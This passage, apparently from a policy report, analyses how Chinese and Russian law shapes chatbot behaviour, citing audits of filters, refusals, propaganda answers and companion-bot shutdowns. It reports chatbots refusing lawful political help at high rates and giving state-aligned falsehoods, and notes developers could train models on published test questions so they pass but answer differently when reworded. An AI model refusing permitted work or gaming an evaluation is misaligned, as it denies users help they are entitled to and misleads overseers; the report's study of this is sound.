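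Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao, although both operate under the same law. The Interim Measures may explain why all five services have filters, but they cannot explain a gap of that size. Each company apparently decides for itself how much to block. The researchers counted blocks but did not grade the political slant of the answers that got through, so Doubao's low count doesn't show that it answered freely.

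The researchers also found some refusals that came from the models themselves: 36 from DeepSeek, 11 from Doubao, eight from Kimi and two from Qwen. Blocks by filters outnumbered these by more than 20 to one. The trained refusals were also inconsistent, appearing on average in three of five tries. Trained framing was inconsistent too. Asked five times in simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had been dismissed, Qwen once denied the dismissal and described a "normal cadre rotation exchange". The other four answers acknowledged it and mentioned reports of an extramarital affair. The researchers think companies use filters because they must block forbidden content every time, and training is too unreliable to do that.

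The researchers ran all of these tests outside mainland China, so the results show what foreign users encountered in early 2025. Mainland users may have faced stricter filters. In February 2025 the researchers also tried the services from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found the same kinds of blocks. South Korea had suspended downloads of DeepSeek's app days earlier, but people in Seoul who used the website still got answers that had passed through a Chinese content filter.

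### How far the rules reach into the models

If only the company's filters restricted a model's answers, a copy running outside the company's service would answer much more freely. Yu tested this in early 2024 with DeepSeek, Baichuan, which comes from a Chinese start-up, and Alibaba's Qwen. Yu asked each model to agree or disagree with seven statements from a questionnaire on Chinese political attitudes and to answer four open-ended questions. Each model got the same questions on its Chinese platform, where the CAC's rules apply more strictly, and on Hugging Face, an American site where developers publish open weights.

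DeepSeek sided with the party on both platforms, which suggests that its position came from training. Qwen's and Baichuan's answers changed with the platform. When asked whether people should be able to mock national leaders without punishment, Qwen on Hugging Face called this freedom a fundamental human right, but on the Chinese platform it answered that this depended on the kind of government. When asked in Chinese about the rule of law, Baichuan's open copy described political interference in China's legal system, while the version on its Chinese website answered that courts act independently.

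Yu suggests that keyword filters may explain part of this difference. That seems unlikely for answers like Baichuan's, because a keyword filter can block an answer but does not produce a different one. Another version of the model, further training or a system prompt on the Chinese platform would better explain such answers. The test was small, and both Qwen and Baichuan sometimes reversed their answers when Yu repeated a question, so some of the contrasts may be due to chance.

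Developers train their models to comply with the rules. Yu reports that DeepSeek set up a group of twenty people to write test cases for different safety categories, and that its safety data included "various sensitive topics". The group worded each question in several ways so that users could not get around the restrictions by rephrasing a request. Downloaded copies of the model keep the effects of this work.

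### Rules for chatbots that act human

China also regulates chatbot behaviour that has little to do with politics. In April 2026 the CAC issued interim measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services, and they took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate human traits and ways of communicating to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Customer service bots and workplace assistants are exempt, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026).

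The large companies responded by removing features. ByteDance told Doubao users that it would switch off custom agents, the characters people create to talk to, on 15 July, and that from 15 October they could no longer retrieve the related data. Alibaba set 10 July as the end date for Qwen's human-like and user-made agents and 15 July for its other agent functions. Users would lose their settings and past conversations. Tencent had withdrawn a similar feature in June, and its users protested about losing their chat histories.

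Many users had treated these characters as partners. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* that users were grieving and that some suspected the government wanted to raise the birth rate.

The withdrawals are better evidence that law changes chatbot behaviour than a comparison of Chinese and American models would be, because the same companies offered human-like characters before the rules and stopped around the date the rules took effect. Doubao's notice cited "product adjustments" rather than the rules, but three competitors are unlikely to have dropped the same popular feature within weeks of each other by chance. The rules concern emotional interaction, so Alibaba apparently went further than required when it also closed its broader agent functions.

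The companies closed a product without needing to change the model weights, so the underlying models can presumably still play a character if a service lets them. The block on foreign chatbots makes the measures more effective, because users who lost a companion on Doubao had no authorised foreign service to move to.

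## Russia and other states that promote domestic or localised models

Russia steers its population's choice of chatbots with fewer prohibitions than China. Under Federal Law No. 243-FZ, which President Vladimir Putin signed on 26 July 2026, foreign models remain legal, but Russian models that pass a test of values can get state support. The government can also decide where people may use only those models. The law singles out no company, so it is not a developer ban, and it does not require approval before a model reaches the public, as Chinese licensing does.

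### Why Russia dropped a general ban

The first version of the bill was much broader. According to the law firm BGP Litigation (2026), it was published on 18 March 2026 and covered the development, introduction and use of AI throughout Russia. mv.legal's *Russia Unveils New AI Bill* warned that it could affect every foreign AI product used in the country. One provision required the use of "trusted" models, which had to meet state standards and process data only inside Russia.

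Businesses disliked that provision, according to *Inside Russia's Sovereign AI Plan and Why It May Not Work*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. The Association of European Businesses also objected to writing "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" into AI development, because the official list includes ideas as vague as "the priority of the spiritual over the material". A presidential council on civil law criticised the draft too, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026) write in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* that the draft looked as if several interest groups had each written a part without consulting the others.

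In June the government replaced the draft with a narrower bill on large models and state support for them. Izvestia (2026) reported on 22 June that Russia would not ban foreign models, and CNews (2026) reported that the government would not require domestic models in every information system.

The weakness of the Russian industry probably contributed more to the retreat than criticism of the drafting did, since the government could have kept a ban and written it better. Kuteynikov and Popovets point out that Russian models rank well outside the top ten even on Russian-language leaderboards. Several are built on Chinese open weights, so a strict ban on foreign models could have affected Russian products too. The government also had less need to block American chatbots because some American companies already restrict access from Russia.

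### Two statuses and what they bring

The law applies to "large foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters. These include small models that run on local hardware. A developer can apply for one of two statuses.

| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Russian company, at least half Russian-owned | Russian company, at least half Russian-owned |
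| Components | Developed entirely in Russia | Foreign components allowed if they have an open licence |
| Processing and storage | In Russia, in data centres owned by Russian companies | In Russia, in data centres owned by Russian companies |
| Content | Must comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | Must comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" |

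*Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, a summary by Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), two lawyers at the firm Lidings, includes the ownership rule. The rule keeps a foreign company from getting either status, however well its model does on the values test.

Developers with a status can receive money, property, loan guarantees and information from the state. According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), they will also be able to train on copyrighted works without the owner's consent if they acquired a copy legally or the work is openly accessible. Draft rules from November would also give them access to government data, except personal data and legally protected secrets. The news agency Prime (2026) reports that developers could ask for data not yet in the state's catalogues.

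Access to data gives the state some influence over pre-training, because a model can pick up a slant from the official texts it is trained on. At a conference on 26 November, Putin urged public authorities and scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material for Russian models, and presented this as a matter of sovereignty over "our thinking" (Kommersant, 2026).

For now, the main pressure on developers comes from the benefits of passing the values test. BFM, a Russian business news site, reported in August that the test would be voluntary but that passing it would open the way to state support and public procurement (BFM (2026)). The large Russian developers have strong reasons to take it. Kuteynikov and Popovets name Sber, T-Bank, Yandex and MTS as the leading developers, and note that all four depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill.

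### A test for spiritual and moral values

The law requires the test but lets the government set the procedure. In August the newspaper Vedomosti described a plan in which accredited laboratories would question each model and try to get round its safeguards. Developers would have to disclose their filters, and the Ministry of Digital Development would make the final decision. The ministry was drafting the rules with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

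The drafts that the ministry published for consultation in late November differ from that plan. A single body, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would carry out the tests with federal money. TV Rain (2026), an independent Russian broadcaster, found the draft procedure on the government's legislation portal. A developer would have to:

- disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters;
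- show that its servers are in Russia; and
- give the institute unlimited access to the model through its API.

The institute would then give the model test tasks and judge its answers against reference data, partly using other models trained as evaluators. After a favourable report, the developer would apply to the ministry, which would check the documents and ask the security agencies to agree. A government commission on digital development would grant the status, and the model would go into a public register (Sostav (2026)). The rules are not final, but the ministry wants the main provisions to take effect on 1 March 2027.

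The test's effect on chatbots will depend on how it scores refusals. Suppose the institute asks who killed the civilians found in Bucha, a Ukrainian town that Russian forces occupied in early 2022. A chatbot could repeat the Russian government's claim that the massacre was staged, or it could decline to answer. If both replies pass, a cautious developer has good reason to make its chatbot refuse, because refusing is safer on questions the institute did not think of. If only the official account passes, the developer must train the model to state it, and users would get a false answer instead of an obvious refusal.

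The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* predicts that developers will restrict their models more than the rules require. Russian law already restricts speech about the war, "extremism" and "foreign agents", and a developer that is unsure what is allowed may make its model refuse more questions, leave out disputed facts or use official terms. Some officials also want filters, including Alexander Shoitov, a deputy minister at the ministry that drafted the law, who said in April that AI should have mechanisms to censor both questions and answers.

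The test could also have less effect than its name suggests. Under the draft, the institute would update and publish its tasks no more than once a year, so developers could train their models on the published questions. A model that gives approved answers to those questions might answer differently when a user rewords them. The institute would also test models through the API, but a company's public app may use a different system prompt or filter.

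### Where Russian models may become compulsory

From March 2027 the government can define cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. The law's explanatory note mentions "sensitive" areas such as government information systems (Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026)). By November the discussion had widened to education, healthcare, public administration and critical infrastructure. Maksut Shadaev, the minister for digital development, wants Russian models to be compulsory in all four, with some exceptions. He expects at least two sovereign models and a larger number of national ones to register in spring 2027.

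The government has not yet decided how strict the rule will be. According to SecurityLab (2026), some participants in a government strategy session wanted to allow only sovereign models, while others wanted to let organisations keep running and retraining open foreign ones. Large companies point out that these foreign models are sometimes better. As a compromise, Shadaev's ministry proposes letting organisations that use a sovereign model run an open foreign one alongside it. Shadaev argues that comparing the two would show where Russian products fall short and push their developers to improve.

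A rule for schools could change exposure much more than the Western bans on officials' use of DeepSeek did, because it could reach most children in the country. Many of their questions would be about history, on which the Russian state has firm views. But pupils could still use another chatbot at home, so the effect would depend on how much of their chatbot use is through school.

Information systems that already have a large model in place on 1 March 2027 have until 1 September 2032 to comply, provided that they process and store their data in Russia. This exemption could cover a hospital that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers, but not one that sends its questions to a company's servers in the United States. The transition favours open-weight models over foreign online services and gives organisations a reason to install such a model before March 2027.

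Putin also wants phone users to be able to choose among AI apps, including Russian ones, so that a phone does not come with a single foreign assistant (Charter 97 (2026), a Belarusian opposition site, quoting the Russian state agency TASS). Although a choice screen would not itself steer users towards a Russian model, it could raise the Russian share because many people never replace the assistant that came with their phone.

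Putin defended these policies at the November conference by arguing that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of people. Western governments that restricted DeepSeek mostly cited data protection and security, whereas the Russian government openly wants to change what chatbots tell people.

### What Russian chatbots answer about the war

Russian chatbots were already avoiding questions about the war before the AI law. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024) describes a complaint by Valery Fadeyev, the head of the president's human rights council. Yandex's assistant Alice and VKontakte's Marusia had refused to answer questions about Bucha and about the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk, two regions of eastern Ukraine that Russia claims. Fadeyev, who had expected Western propaganda from ChatGPT,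 noted that it did have answers. His complaint suggests that refusing to answer may not satisfy officials, even when it avoids a forbidden statement.

Policy Genome, a project founded by the Ukrainian researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi, published a more systematic test in January 2026. The project asked the chatbots Alice, DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok seven questions on Russian claims about the war, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The questions included who provoked the war, whether the Bucha massacre was staged and whether Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas region.

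Samokhodskyi's *I tested Russia's AI. It knows the truth* reports that 86% of Alice's answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin propaganda, while in English Alice refused 86% of the questions. DeepSeek correctly named Russia as the aggressor in English and Ukrainian, but 29% of its Russian answers used Kremlin terms such as "special military operation". The four American chatbots were accurate in 86–95% of cases and endorsed none of the propaganda.

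These percentages come from only seven questions. They match a count of one result per question in each language, since six out of seven is 86% and two out of seven is 29%. Policy Genome chose subjects on which Russian propaganda makes false claims, so the result is little evidence of how often Alice misleads people in ordinary use. Even if the questions had been a random sample of all questions about the war, six endorsements out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%.

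The difference between languages is harder to explain by chance. Alice refused six of the seven English questions, so it could have endorsed propaganda in at most one. If language made no difference, a gap at least that large, with more endorsements in Russian, would arise less than 2% of the time.

Comparing the chatbots' answers in Russian is more useful for judging the effect of a government's choice. All six got the same questions, and Alice endorsed propaganda far more often than DeepSeek used Kremlin terms, so language alone cannot explain Alice's answers. But Euronews (2026) does not list Sber's GigaChat among the chatbots tested. Because Alice was the only Russian product, the test cannot separate the effect of Russian law from that of Yandex's own decisions.

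Samokhodskyi also recorded Alice's screen as it answered a question about Bucha. A correct answer, which held Russian forces responsible, appeared for a few seconds before a refusal replaced it. Output filters on Chinese services produce the same effect. The model could produce the correct answer, and other software probably removed it. The recording does not support Samokhodskyi's stronger conclusion that Alice "knows the truth". Such a filter can explain Alice's refusals but not its false answers in Russian.

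Other tests of Russian chatbots found more evasion than propaganda. The Atlantic Council cites a 2025 study in which GigaChat and YandexGPT often refused outright to answer. The Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* reports that both models evaded questions about Crimea and Bucha by offering to change the subject or replying with neutral phrases. The centre campaigns for Ukraine, and its summary gives no figures for how often the models did this.

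Russia Matters, a project at Harvard University, got a different result when it asked several chatbots which leader or country had started the war. Alice first declined to answer, saying there were topics on which it "could be mistaken", but when pressed it answered "Russia". Like every other chatbot in the comparison, it also called the conflict a war rather than a special military operation. Yandex may have changed Alice between the tests, or the language and wording of the questions may explain the difference.

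None of these tests can measure the effect of the 2026 law, because the values test has not begun, but they offer a baseline. Researchers could repeat the questions after Alice and GigaChat have gone through the institute's test, to see whether official answers have replaced refusals.

### Russian models for other governments

The law also makes promoting Russian AI abroad a state aim. Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops GigaChat, is looking for customers in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Reuters in June that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign models, but would be cheaper and easier to adapt to local needs.

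In July 2025, Russia and Belarus announced a joint AI model based on "traditional values". Sergei Glazyev, the secretary of the two countries' Union State, said young people were vulnerable to manipulation by American and Chinese models (The Moscow Times' *Russia and Belarus to Develop AI Rooted in 'Traditional Values'* (2025)).

A government that buys a Russian model could get political answers that differ from Russia's. The Atlantic Council points out that the buyer could ask for its own filters, for example to suppress opposition content or describe protests as security threats. The answers would also depend on whether the buyer runs its own copy or rents a service from Russia, and the Russian law does not specify which.

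### Foreign products adapted to a country

A government can also ask a foreign developer to change its product. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with governments, with an initial goal of ten projects. The company promised AI "of, by and for the needs of each particular country". According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), the main uncertainty at the time was how far OpenAI would customise ChatGPT for its partners.

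OpenAI's *Our approach to localization*, published in February 2026, allows a local version of ChatGPT to change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify anything that OpenAI adds.

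Under this policy, a government could make the chatbot refuse openly, but not silently omit facts or slant its answers. By contrast, someone who asks Alice about Bucha in Russian can receive a falsehood without warning. The policy would conflict with any law that required a chatbot to present the state's account as fact or barred it from mentioning the censorship. OpenAI would then have to break its own rule, break the law or leave the market.

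The policy is so far only a statement of OpenAI's intentions. Tone and substance are hard to separate in political answers, where the choice between calling an event a "riot" or a "protest" can affect both. In early 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. Auditors could test the policy by asking that version and the ordinary one the same political questions in both Arabic and English.

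Apple faces a stricter version of the problem in China, where ChatGPT is unavailable. On iPhones elsewhere, its assistant Siri can pass questions to ChatGPT. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that Apple had chosen Alibaba's AI for iPhones in China. Bloomberg reported the same month that Apple planned to keep its own models on the phones but add Alibaba software that could filter their output to meet Chinese rules. With this arrangement, customers in Shanghai and San Francisco could buy the same American phone and get different political answers from it. Counting phones or apps by the brand's nationality would not show that difference.

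## How refusals differ by the developer's country, and whether law explains it

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, compared 14 models: seven American, three Chinese, two Russian, one French and one Israeli. They asked each model about each of 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists, soldiers and political scientists, in every official United Nations language the model supports. Of the 156,486 replies, 3.3% were refusals.

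The paper calls refusals "hard censorship" and sorts them into error messages, stock texts that recur word for word, and refusals the model words itself. Error messages and stock texts suggest a service filter, while refusals in the model's own words more likely come from its training. The paper calls omissions "soft censorship". To find them, the researchers identified facts, such as crimes and human-rights records, that at least 80% of the models mentioned, and checked which models left them out. They use "censorship" without implying intent.

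GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and both had very high refusal rates in Russian. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about anyone else. With Google's default safety filters on, Gemini refused more than any other Western model, most often when asked about people from its home country, the United States, and from other developed countries.

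The paper concludes that censorship mostly targets the provider's home audience. This fits five of the 14 models well, but most of the others show no clear link to the developer's country. Wenxiaoyan, from the Chinese company Baidu, seldom refused questions about Chinese figures, although Baidu's website blocked more than any of the other four Chinese services that Ablove and colleagues tested. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most in Arabic, not Chinese, while Claude and GPT-4o refused more in Chinese than in other languages.

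Some of the refusals may be harmless, because a model's reply that it doesn't recognize a minor politician may be accurate. The results on omission are even weaker for China, because only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures had any fact that 80% of the models agreed on, and most of the models used to set that standard were Western.

### Questions drawn from China's own censorship

Refusals may have been so rare because censors have little interest in most politicians. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) used 145 questions on much more sensitive topics, drawn from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Wikipedia pages that China had individually blocked. The topics include the man who stood in front of the tanks in 1989, the religious movement Falun Gong, and the mass detentions in Xinjiang.

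The two political scientists put the questions to four Chinese and five American models through APIs. They aimed for 100 separate conversations with each model and asked every question once per conversation, in random order. A program counted a short reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", and its classifications matched human judgement more than 90% of the time.

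When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot (another Baidu product) 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The highest American rate came from an "uncensored" version of Llama 2, so a rate of two or three per cent may be little more than measurement error, but the Chinese rates are far above that.

Refusals also varied by political subject. Pan and Xu found that BaiChuan refused questions about democracy movements most often, followed by ethnic issues and protests. It rarely refused questions about China's leaders, their policies or historical events, and the other Chinese models showed a similar pattern. The models sometimes refused harmless questions too. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

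Some replies that were not refusals still left out the key facts or got them wrong. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses contained none of the key facts, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. Such errors may not reflect censorship, because models also produce false answers when their training data contains little about a subject, and BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's error rates were within the American range.

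The Chinese models' answers were shorter on average, but this is weak evidence of censorship. Excluding refusals, DeepSeek's answers averaged about 390–425 characters and ChatGLM's 447, while GPT-4's averaged 382–390. Much of the overall difference comes from GPT-4o, whose answers averaged nearly 1,000 characters.

Seven of the study's nine models date from 2023, and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o date from 2025. The study is therefore better evidence of how the first generation of Chinese chatbots behaved than of how current ones behave.

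### Language, markets and release dates

Pan and Xu considered several explanations for the gap other than China's 2023 rules. For example, the Chinese models may have learned from different text, because decades of censorship have removed accounts of many events from the Chinese-language internet. If this were the whole explanation, models should refuse far more in Chinese than in English. All of them refused somewhat more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

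This shows that the language of the question cannot explain the gap. It is weaker evidence against training text as the cause, because a model uses the same weights in both languages, so what it learned or failed to learn from Chinese sources can also affect its answers in English.

Chinese companies also serve different customers and may have less computing power or money. A model that was simply weaker or more cautious would refuse all kinds of questions, so Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive ones, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the Charity Law and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, which is good evidence that the Chinese models are not just more cautious in general.

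The same comparison does less to rule out censored training text as an explanation. To confirm that the 30 subjects were less sensitive, Pan and Xu checked that information about them was available on Baidu's censored search engine, so a developer can also find plenty of Chinese text about them. A model trained on that text would know less about the other 115 subjects, and the program counted phrases such as "I do not know" as signs of refusal.

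The release dates give some support to the legal explanation. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the rules took effect on 15 August 2023, and it refused far less than the three Chinese models released afterwards. American models changed little over the same period. But this compares models from different companies, and only one of the Chinese models came out before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain why it was more open.

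Differences in refusals may also reflect the models' age. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) graded 20 models against China's content requirements in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*. Two models from before 2024, China's Yi-34B and a model from the French company Mistral, scored low on compliance and refused little. Mistral had no Chinese licence to protect, so early models may have been less restrictive whatever law applied to them.

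### The same request in Guangzhou, Lyon and Riverton

Liu and colleagues avoided some of the doubts that arise when comparing companies by comparing each model with itself. They tested four recent Chinese models and four American ones: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In each request, an "ordinary citizen" asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a campaign over the minimum wage. The researchers wrote three versions of every request, changing only the names of the cities and the government. One version was set in Chinese cities such as Guangzhou and Wuhan, one in cities in a foreign democracy, such as Lyon and Marseille, and one in invented places such as Riverton and Oakvale.

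The Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in fictional places. The lower rate for fictional places shows that an unfamiliar place name alone does not cause the refusals. The American models also refused more often when the setting was China (22.9%, compared with 0% for foreign democracies and 0.3% for fictional places).

| Model | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a foreign democracy | Change when the request involves organising others |
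|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 points |
| Average of the four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | +27.1 points |
| Average of the four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | +14.5 points |

Neither a model's general caution nor the activity can explain these gaps, since both were the same in the two versions. The coding also looks reliable. Two AI reviewers classified the replies, and people who checked a sample of 480 without seeing those labels found nearly the same gap between China and abroad.

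The test does not show that Chinese models single out their home country. All the real foreign settings were democracies, so the models may be reacting to China itself or to any country where organising a protest is dangerous. Versions set in Moscow or Tehran would help distinguish these possibilities. The second would also fit the American models. China is not their home country, but they may have learned that such requests put the user at risk.

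An earlier test found no such pattern. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that a model that often complied with requests about one country's censored content complied about as often for other countries. It tested older models, including Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, and the content differed from country to country. Liu and colleagues' method better isolates the effect of the setting because it changed only the names.

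The column for foreign democracies is the most relevant to a government outside China that is considering a ban. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen would refuse to help someone plan a petition in Lyon about one time in eight or nine, while the American models would almost never refuse. Replacing DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen would therefore remove some refusals, but far fewer than the 86.1% figure suggests. Replacing Doubao would remove many more.

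### Organising and criticising

The last column of the table tests an idea from research on Chinese social media. A government might censor to silence its critics, or it might tolerate criticism but stop people from acting together. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) tried to determine which goal guided China's censors. During the first half of 2011, the researchers downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors could read them, then later checked which posts had disappeared.

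They found 87 bursts of discussion and traced each to an event. For each burst, they took the share of posts that censors removed and subtracted the share removed on the same topic at other times. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with collective-action potential, such as protests or the arrest of a protest organiser. It was −1 point for government policies and −4 for other news. If an event could lead people to act together, censors removed posts about it that praised the government as well as posts that attacked it.

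One heavily censored subject was a non-political event, a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province after the Fukushima nuclear accident. It followed a rumour that iodine in salt protects against radiation. King and colleagues think the censors removed posts about it because someone other than the government had prompted a crowd to act.

*Dilemma of Criticism*, a later article on Chinese media censorship, contrasts this account with research that found the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. On that view, criticism can be dangerous to the party even if it doesn't lead to protests.

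Liu and colleagues applied the distinction to chatbots. Half of their political requests asked for help organising other people, through a protest, petition, boycott, sit-in, strike or public meeting. The other half asked for help with something a person could do alone, such as writing an opinion piece. Within each half, some requests supported the government's policy and others opposed it.

The Chinese models refused 32.6% of the solitary tasks and 59.7% of the organising ones. Refusals rose for government supporters, from 23.6% to 53.7%, as well as for opponents, from 41.7% to 65.7%. Training a model only to block criticism should not make it refuse to help organise a rally for a government policy, so this result fits King and colleagues' theory.

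In another respect, the models went further than the human censors of 2011. They refused about 42% of requests to express opposition without organising anyone, whereas King and colleagues found that censors generally left such criticism online. Supporters of the legitimacy theory would find these refusals less surprising.

When the researchers asked the models in Chinese to classify requests instead of helping with them, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi labelled 95.2% of the solitary criticism correctly, so mistaking it for mobilisation does not explain their refusals. Doubao refused even to classify 61 of 72 organising requests about Chinese politics, though it classified requests about charity drives and other non-political events in the same cities.

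Liu and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers may block too much as a precaution, much as the Atlantic Council predicts for Russian developers. A state that wants to hear complaints about corrupt officials might prefer a narrower restriction, but developers don't benefit from hearing them.

The effect of organising varied widely between companies. Doubao's refusals rose by 49 points, whereas DeepSeek's did not rise. DeepSeek refused nearly every request about Chinese politics, whether or not it involved other people. Organising also made the Chinese models refuse non-political requests more often, by about eight points.

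After allowing for that, the additional effect in politics was 18.8 points. It is statistically significant if the 18 policy topics are the units of analysis (p = 0.037), but not if the four models are (p = 0.26). The result is fairly strong evidence about how these four models reacted across topics, but weak evidence about Chinese models in general.

The American models also refused organising tasks more often than solitary ones (15.0% against 0.5%). The increase was about 7 points for supporters of the government and 22 points for its opponents, so the American models' refusals depended more on which side the organisers took.

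### Fewer open refusals in Chinese

Those results come from requests in English, but few people in Wuhan would plan a petition in English. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models. Organising had almost the same effect as in English, about 29 points, but the gap between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from 62 points to 18.4.

The China gap is smaller in Chinese than in English partly because the models withheld help in less obvious ways. In Chinese, 23% of the political replies were evasive or heavily qualified and gave only part of the help, compared with 2% in English. Counting these replies as failures widens the gap in Chinese to 32.3 points, which is still only about half the English figure, so they do not explain the whole difference. The coding of the Chinese replies is preliminary.

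A similar change may be happening between generations of models. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that can read images as well as text. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen, refusals went from 9.0% to 5.4%, 2.0% and then 4.6%, while the share of replies that promoted the Chinese government's account rose from 4.8% to 33.0%.

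The four Qwen models also differ in size and design, so the trend has no single clear cause. Still, the trend shows that a falling refusal rate is poor evidence that a chatbot has become more open. Someone comparing a 2023 audit with a 2026 one could wrongly conclude that Chinese models had become freer when they had only become less likely to refuse explicitly.

### Nationality is a poor guide to general caution

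Chinese models might refuse more requests about China without being stricter on other subjects. Liu and colleagues tested whether these models are especially strict about politics as a whole, using clearly harmful requests instead of lawful ones. They paired 58 political requests, on subjects such as rigging an election or planning a coup, with 58 non-political ones of similar severity.

| Model | Harmful political requests refused | Harmful non-political requests refused |
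|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.7% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 87.9% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek | 79.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.7% | 84.2% |

The Chinese models' refusal rate was 24.1 points higher than the American models' on political requests and 5.7 points higher on the others, a difference of 18.4 points. Of the 70 ways to assign the country labels to the models, 17 would produce a difference at least this large (p = 0.243), so chance is a plausible explanation.

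The difference in the table comes from GPT-4o and especially Gemini, which refused far fewer political requests than the Chinese models did. GPT-5.5 and Claude refused about as many as the Chinese models. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference falls to −0.9 points. A ban on DeepSeek would increase political refusals if its users moved to GPT-5.5, but reduce them sharply if they moved to Gemini.

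Refusal rates on questions about international conflicts are equally mixed. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fully refused 21.1% of the main prompts and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.7 refused 20.3%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B refused 10.6%, Google's Gemma 0.7% and a Mistral model none. OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS-20B refused only 0.7%, so the gap between the two OpenAI models was about as large as the largest gap between models from different countries.

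Some foreign models meet even China's own content requirements. Of the 11 that Cui and colleagues tested, five met the threshold for compliance. Claude 4.5 complied 98.3% of the time, slightly more than the Chinese model Qwen3 at 98.0%, and GPT-5.1 complied 95.7% of the time. Three AI models graded the replies, and their majority verdict matched the legal experts' verdict on 98.8% of a sample of 249.

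A model can comply by refusing, so Claude's score does not mean it repeated the party's views. Many of the requirements also cover things developers everywhere try to prevent, such as discrimination and illegal business practices. Chinese and foreign models behaved alike on commercial matters and differed most on China's constitution and "core socialist values", where a foreign company has least reason to share the regulator's view.

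### How much the law explains

Direct evidence shows that the Chinese state pressures developers. Specialised teams from the internet regulator, the CAC, audited models for "high rates of appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions, according to a Carnegie Endowment report that Pan and Xu quote. From April to July 2025 the CAC also ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. It reported afterwards that companies including 360 and DeepInsight had improved the software that blocks politically sensitive content. The CAC has an interest in claiming success, and its report gives no refusal rates, but the report does describe companies changing their products in response to official demands.

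Law therefore probably explains some of the refusals, but these audits, like the filter tests, show wide differences between Chinese companies. BaiChuan refused almost twice as often as Ernie Bot, although both came out after the rules took effect. Doubao reacts strongly to organising, while DeepSeek does not react at all.

The American models' extra refusals about China show that a weaker version of the same pattern can also arise without Chinese law. Liu and colleagues consider three possible causes of the Chinese models' broad restrictions: caution under uncertain rules, safety training that carries over to political topics, and the models' training text. Their experiment measures behaviour, so it cannot determine how much each contributes.

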